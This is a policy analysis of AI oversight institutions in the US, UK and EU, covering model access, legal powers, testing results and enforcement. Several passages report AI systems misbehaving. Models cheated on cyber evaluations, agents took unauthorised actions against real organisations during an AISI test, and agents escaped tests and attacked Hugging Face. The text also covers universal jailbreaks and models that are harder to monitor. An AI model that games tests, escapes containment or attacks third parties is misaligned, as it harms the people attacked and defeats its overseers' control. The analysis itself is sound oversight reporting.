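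Critics answer that the arrangements are less voluntary and less predictable than the administration claims. After the block on Fable, a request from the White House carried a threat that no law had defined. Hoefer points out that a series of individual decisions can work like a rule that nobody has publicly proposed or opened to comment. Companies cannot see the standard in advance or challenge its wording. Secrecy also weakens Ferguson's argument about competition, because the large developers that previewed the framework know more about it than their smaller rivals.

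Both companies that went through the process wanted more settled rules. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law, and that the June order against its models did not meet that standard. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both pressing the administration to write down how it reviews new models. Both have an interest in detailed rules, because a large company can afford to follow them and gains from knowing when it may release a product. But their complaint weakens the claim that developers need voluntary coordination to move quickly.

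Clayton has said that he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and he cites the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, and the Federal Reserve. Both bodies rely on continual discussion with the firms they supervise, but they can also compel those firms to produce records and punish them for breaking the rules, so a firm cannot simply withdraw from the discussion.

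## The UK AI Security Institute and the international network of institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same models as CAISI and has no more legal power over the companies that make them. It cannot demand a model, block a release or fine a developer. But it has much more money and staff, and it gained influence with the prime minister in the same year that the White House stopped CAISI from publishing most of its work.

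### An institute that ministers can rename

AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Parliament has never passed a law establishing it, so ministers have been free to change it, as officials in Washington changed CAISI. In February 2025 DSIT, the science and technology department that then housed the institute, announced its present name and a narrower job in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. AISI would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, leave out bias and freedom of speech, and run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

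UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. AISI found that an AI agent's measured ability rises when evaluators let it use more computing power on a task, so an evaluator without enough computing power for long runs will underestimate the model's ability.

Published comparisons of AISI's and CAISI's budgets differ because they use different American figures. Transformer puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's, counting the loan that brings CAISI's 2026 total to about $15 million. The Associated Press puts it at about eight times, counting only the $10 million from Congress. At $1.30 to the pound, for example, AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 5.7 times the first figure and 8.6 times the second. The smaller ratio better reflects what CAISI could spend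 in 2026, and the larger one what it can expect each year once the loan runs out.

### Close to the prime minister

AISI's staff also work closely with ministers and the security agencies. In August 2025 Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser and began splitting her time between the two jobs, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). The following month Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. AISI works with GCHQ's public arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on protecting their networks.

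Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports him. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* describes the move as part of a plan to strengthen the centre of government. In September, Leung became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's new AI taskforce.

Closeness to the head of government has had different effects in the two countries. White House officials halted most of CAISI's publications, whereas Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter it had written to him about the growing risks. In the letter, AISI warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and used it to argue for an international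 agreement.

However, AISI's warning supported a cause that Burnham had already taken up. A finding that embarrassed him would be a better test of AISI's independence, but there is no public example of one. AISI has also been slow to answer to Parliament. In Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, the committee's chairman complained that AISI had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when members would be away.

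### Promises at Bletchley Park

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading AI developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By February 2024, AISI reported that it had begun such testing. But that spring, Politico reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models.

In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to report the developer's reasons. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the committee also wanted AISI to disclose which models it had tested, what it had found and whether it had asked for changes. Naming developers would have created a consequence for breaking a voluntary promise. The American accident investigators create similar pressure by publishing the replies to their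 recommendations.

Access then improved. AISI and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on research into more than 30 leading systems over two years, though that total includes work on models already on sale. Google DeepMind expanded its research agreement with AISI the same month, and Microsoft began a partnership in May 2026. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before its release, and Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version, which performed better.

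### The White House hold

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Similar American organisations had received access. Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly, but AISI later wrote that, according to the company, no organisation outside the United States had the model. This suggests that Anthropic withheld access because AISI is not American, more than because of any complaint about AISI itself.

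When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked in the Commons about the refusal, Burnham replied in general terms about AI's risks and uses. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson who pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

Later that month the press reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until after an American review. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The two governments' institutes had signed an agreement in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, but the agreement did not prevent the hold.

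On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that he was confident this would continue. But he did not promise that it would last, and said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

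AISI now needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the White House's to evaluate an American model. If each agreed independently 95% of the time, AISI would miss about one American model in ten. Britain has also lost some bargaining power, because a company that wants to please both governments can blame a refusal on Washington.

The hold could also have removed a useful second check. Transformer credits AISI with routinely finding weaknesses that other government agencies miss. If so, British and American testing of the same model is redundancy in Landau's sense, and allowing only Americans to test would leave more faults undetected.

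### What AISI has measured

AISI's early results mostly tracked how fast models were improving. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and a model completed an expert-level task for the first time that year.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, the 32-step exercise that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI concluded that skill in cyberattacks increasingly comes from general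 progress in programming and working independently. If so, developers cannot avoid the danger just by leaving hacking out of a model's training.

AISI has also looked for faults in its own measurements. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may pass a test without having the skill being tested, so its score can be too high.

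The same month, one of AISI's evaluations did harm outside the laboratory when its agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during the test, a routine one in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. AISI disclosed the incident, and in October it traced an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and described changes to its own security. Developers lend AISI versions of their models with the protections removed, so a lapse like this gives them a reason to lend less.

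### A network built to last beyond 2026

AISI spent five months building a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no planted way in. The models received no passwords and had to gain administrative control of the research section without human help. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

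On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two AI models had solved its hardened cyber range (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*; Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
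| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6, released generally in July, had no successful runs, while GPT-6 Astra, which followed about two months later, succeeded in every completed run. AISI therefore took longer to build the test than OpenAI took to produce a model that could pass it.

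AISI listed several reasons not to treat the network as a real company:

- OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them.
- AISI had disabled one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
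- The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

A setup error also put the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside. Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest a true failure rate below about 22%, at 95% confidence, but repeating the run did not fix the problem because all twelve runs had the same error. The next version will test starting points inside and outside the network separately.

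Some of AISI's other choices may have made the models look weaker than they are. A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could all have improved their results. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured.

The NCSC called the result a significant step up. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The NCSC nevertheless told British organisations to reassess their resilience and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

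### Fixes, but no known delays

The best public evidence that AISI has changed models concerns their safeguards. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. AISI had been reporting weaknesses to developers, and the government says AISI and the developers fixed them together. But developers also employ their own testers, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from AISI. Every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

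AISI's findings reach model developers, and the system cards (developers' published safety reports) for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit it with several. A listing is evidence that the developer accepted the finding, but the developer may not have fully fixed the weakness. AISI also tests protections that the public never sees, and in July 2026 it described attacking the internal systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models.

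AISI has no comparable record of delaying or stopping releases. In 2024 it said that it would not "hold responsibility for any release decisions". The two best-known interventions of 2026, the block on Fable and Mythos and the delay of GPT-5.6, came from the US government.

AISI had access to GPT-6 Astra early enough to influence its release. On 28 September, when people were already using the model, AISI reported that it had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI may have told OpenAI earlier, and OpenAI may have changed something, but neither has described a delay. The Zero Energy results also came out after GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale. AISI judged that they supported the "Critical" rating for cyber danger that OpenAI had already given both models, so they did not change that rating.

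### The network of institutes

Other countries have set up their own institutes, most with less access to unreleased models than Britain's. Ten members launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The American institute chaired it at first. Around the end of 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and AISI took over as coordinator. The coordinator can arrange meetings and propose joint work, but it cannot order a member to run a test or make a developer supply a model.

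The members' main joint work in the network's first year was three testing exercises.

| Exercise | What the members tested | Models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, answers that contradict a supplied text, and several languages | Meta's Llama 3.1, open-weight |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, both open-weight |
| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | A mix of open-weight and closed models |

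In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same model on their own equipment. They found that small differences in method or in how an institute set up the model could change the score. As Landau would have expected, an institute working alone could have mistaken a quirk of its setup for a property of the model.

Singapore led the second exercise, for which the members translated more than 6,000 prompts. The models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The members also had an AI model grade the answers and checked its grades against human judgments. Its reliability varied too. A national institute working alone would have had trouble finding people to judge answers in Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, so the network pooled a scarce resource instead of repeating work.

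In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cyberattacks. The members mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, which act over many steps and can fail in ways that the final answer doesn't show. The exercise is therefore better evidence about testing methods than about which models are dangerous.

Open-weight models suited joint testing because no developer had to agree to it. Ten institutes can download the same model, change its settings and publish what they find. They can also easily get access to closed models that companies sell to the public, though on the seller's terms and with safeguards in place. A joint test of an unreleased model would be much harder to arrange, because the developer would have to trust every member with it, and any member's government might object.

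The exercises avoided that difficulty, but members learned less from them about the strongest models. The gap between open-weight and closed models may be narrowing. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models matched the cyberattack skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A network that could test only open-weight models would still learn about each new dangerous capability months after the public had access to it.

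The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on shared testing practices. Britain has also made agreements with individual countries, which require fewer governments to consent. One with Australia, signed in May 2026, covers sharing information on models' abilities and, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, could lead to staff exchanges. Burnham has since offered AISI's expertise to other governments.

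### A bill that has not appeared

In January 2025 the British government promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and a legal basis for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the planned bill would make developers' existing promises legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

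The bill never appeared. Instead, the July 2026 reorganisation brought AISI closer to ministers. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no sign of movement under Burnham. In April 2026, Narayan had told Parliament that regulators should supervise the vast majority of AI systems where people use them, and that AISI's role was to supply evidence.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of Parliament, disagreed on 14 September 2026. It found that British law mostly applies once an AI system is in use, so the burden falls more on users than on designers. No regulator can test a system before release or block a dangerous one. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a new law with stricter duties for riskier systems and a single AI regulator able to enforce them. However, Mondaq's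 *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* notes that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, did not consider AI's challenges to privacy "insurmountable" under existing legislation.

The Commons business committee went further on the most capable models. Its report listed ten weaknesses, including the lack of any legal power to access models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee proposed a regulator that could demand independent checks, pause risky training and delay or prohibit a release. AISI would stay separate and supply the technical evidence, while ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

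The American accident investigators are separate from the aviation regulator in the same way. A developer may speak more openly to testers who cannot punish it. But the separation would be only partial, because the developer would know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator and lead to a ban.

Burnham gave the government's answer on 30 November at the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees. He wanted an international agreement before any British AI bill. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will seek a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's aims, which include human control of AI, prompt reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also asked companies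 to be open with AISI, whose access remains voluntary for now.

Putting international agreement first makes sense for a country with no major AI developer of its own, because most decisions about training and release happen elsewhere. But the plan depends on governments that may not want an agreement. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

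A British law would have limits too. Britain's main leverage over foreign developers is access to its market, so the obvious rule would ban selling a powerful model in Britain until AISI has tested it. That rule would have covered GPT-6 Astra, whose developer had already agreed to testing, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had given to nobody outside the United States. Developers might also release their models later in Britain or not at all. The law would help most with developers that want British customers but would rather not be tested. It would also make AISI less dependent on the goodwill of companies and the interest of the current prime minister.

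## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets officials demand access to an AI model and fine a company that refuses. The AI Office enforces the Act's rules on models. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, needs companies' consent for access, and the American order of June 2026 rules out licensing.

The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a separate agency. According to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, it is a "function" of the Commission, and every reference to it in the Act means the Commission. Its staff therefore cannot fine a company if the Commission does not want to.

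The rules cover general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks, chemical or biological incidents and loss of control over the model.

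### From documents to withdrawal

The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the powers in Article 91, Article 92, Article 93 and Article 101.

| Article | What the Commission may do to a provider | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and any other information needed to check compliance | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it | The documents were insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board of member states |
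| 93 | Request compliance, measures to reduce a risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The step must be necessary and appropriate. Measures to reduce a risk require an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider broke the rules or failed to meet a request, intentionally or negligently |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the first three powers as a sequence of escalating steps. The Office can skip a step, though, because Article 92 lets it evaluate a systemic risk even if the company's documents were complete.

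The word "request" in Article 93 understates the power, because providers can be fined for ignoring one. They can also be fined for failing to give access for an evaluation, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €300 million, while one with €50 million could owe up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

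Fining a company takes time because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and, if asked, give it access to the case file. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so a fine may well concern a model that few people still use. In urgent cases, if the Commission sees signs of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

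### Access down to the weights

The Commission's powers to evaluate models became more concrete on 20 July 2026, when it adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. The regulation allows the Commission to demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, if that access suits the purpose of the evaluation.

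The provider must also remove technical constraints that would seriously hamper the test. These probably include a model's safeguards, which developers switch off for British and American testers only by agreement. The Commission can require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do, so that the provider cannot learn the test questions and train a later model on them.

The Commission may also set a minimum speed and volume at which the model must respond. A company may then have to devote its own machines to the evaluation, which gives the Commission something close to command over the company's computing power.

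EU law cannot lift another government's restrictions. An EU decision would not have released Anthropic from the American export controls of June 2026.

### What changed in 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. Models already on the market before those duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

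The Digital Omnibus amendments, passed in 2026, did not change these dates. They postponed most rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. The Commission's edition, which marks amended passages, shows none in Articles 91 to 93.

However, the amendments strengthened the Office's authority over finished AI products. Under the revised Article 75, it has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and for those built into very large online platforms. For these systems, the new Article 75a lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Article 75c adds periodic penalty payments for companies that refuse to comply. These inspection powers do not apply to models as such or extend to an American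 developer's headquarters.

Most of the other bodies struggled for years to get more authority, but the AI Office gained it in a package meant largely to make the Act easier for businesses to follow.

### Models that have not gone on sale

It is less clear whether the Office can act before a model reaches the market. The Act exempts research, and the lawyers in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, argue that the exemption covers testing. This matters because, over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

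According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they will apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

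The AI Office can demand access to models that companies sell in the EU. If the lawyers are right, it has no right to demand access to unreleased models, which AISI can examine with the companies' consent. Interim measures help only if the Office already knows enough about a coming model to suspect an infringement. A model that a company keeps out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, would presumably fall outside the Office's powers altogether.

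### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to help providers meet their duties, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). The last is for providers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, and Lawfare also lists Amazon.

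Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties behind it are mandatory, and a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Signing does not prove compliance either. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page that reproduces the lawmakers' reasons for the amendments, states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory has obeyed the law.

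The Code adds little to the Office's access to models, since the right to test comes from Article 92. It mainly helps by giving companies a common way to document their work, and the Office can demand that documentation under Article 91. Signatories have committed to reducing risks, reporting incidents and correcting faults.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says outside experts must also test very capable models. If the developer chooses those experts, the Office reads results from testers it did not select. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the computing power companies use.

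### Who would run a test?

That would take skilled staff, and the law does not set how many the Office will have. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the Office. Recital 29 of the Omnibus calls for "adequate human, financial and technical resources" and enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But the recital is not binding, gives no figure and does not change the EU's budget procedure. The Pentagon's testing director had a binding promise of enough staff and still lost most of the office's civilian posts in 2025.

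Enforcement priorities also compete for the same staff. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Euronews (2026) that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, but should also examine threats to fundamental rights.

The Commission can bring in independent experts to evaluate a model. It may choose them through an open call, buy the work under the EU's procurement rules or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the evaluation's independence but leaves fewer experts to choose from, since people with recent experience of testing frontier models have often worked with the companies that make them. American accident investigators accepted less independence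 in exchange for expertise when they let manufacturers' engineers help establish the facts.

Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the Office's lead scientific adviser, a job that includes supporting model testing. The scientific panel has 60 members, who are independent experts and not employees, so the Office can offer them an evaluation but cannot assign them one. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which is one of the main grounds for an evaluation, or ask the Commission to demand information. The Commission may decline to act on either.

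### National authorities

The Office must also work with the authorities of 27 member states, which enforce the rules for most other AI systems. The amendments require these authorities to cooperate actively and give the Office the help it needs. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must assist, with the police if necessary. But under Article 75a, a national authority only "may" carry out an investigation that the Office requests. The Office also needs a national authority's agreement to borrow its experts.

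Information also flows the other way. A national authority that cannot get information about the model inside a high-risk product can ask the Office to obtain it, and the Office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. If an authority suspects a violation in a system that only the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to look into it. The Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it will not. This resembles the duty to reply that American accident investigators rely on, although here a central body must reply to national authorities.

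Giving one office sole charge of models should prevent duplication, since 27 authorities might otherwise each demand the same documents from the same developer. But an authority that doubts the Office's judgment of a model can then ask only the Office itself for another assessment.

Legal duties cannot make up for authorities that governments have been slow to create, and the Omnibus gives this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Office also depends on the AI Board, which it must consult before an evaluation, though it does not need the Board's approval. The Board's next regular meeting is in early March 2027, so an earlier evaluation would need a separate consultation.

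### Requests, but no known evaluation

The Office first used its powers three weeks after receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests for information to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

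One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material or joined informal talks with the Office. The Commission did not name the recipients, though some were Chinese.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, companies do not have to answer a simple request, but must not mislead the Commission if they do. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, so a provider that did not answer because of the title would have risked a fine.

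OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. According to Constantin, who draws on a Euronews report, the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

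In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained why the Commission had questioned the two companies a second time. They had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A legal duty to report cannot give the Commission information that the companies themselves lack.

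On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By then the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no order under Article 93 and no fine. The Office's power to examine a model from the inside is therefore untested, and nobody outside knows whether its requests have changed how either company works.

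### Does the threat of a fine help?

Legal power can make voluntary cooperation easier, because a company that refuses an informal request can expect a formal one. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their incidents before its powers took effect, according to The Financial Express. Close dialogue with the Commission also spared some providers a request, according to Virkkunen's explanation in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

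A company under scrutiny can also offer a commitment to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. The companies that signed the White House accord in September made promises that nobody can enforce in this way.

The best-documented example of access to a model supports either view. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed to share it in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Anthropic may have agreed because the EU's powers were due to take effect in August. But AISI, which was not due to receive such powers, had tested Mythos Preview before its release.

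Compulsion can also make companies more guarded. Documents a company hands over voluntarily may be used in a case against it, and a rival in other proceedings might gain limited access to them through its outside lawyers under the implementing regulation. Even an invitation to a "structured dialogue", the Act's term for informal talks before a formal step, can restart the five-year period in which the Commission may impose a fine. A careful lawyer would want to attend such talks, and engineers speak less freely when lawyers are listening. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative" and the requests since then as a sign that the grace period is over.

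Companies can also delay or skip a European release, as they might under a British law, or seek support from the US government. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which would have to fine an American developer and also conducts Europe's trade negotiations with the United States.
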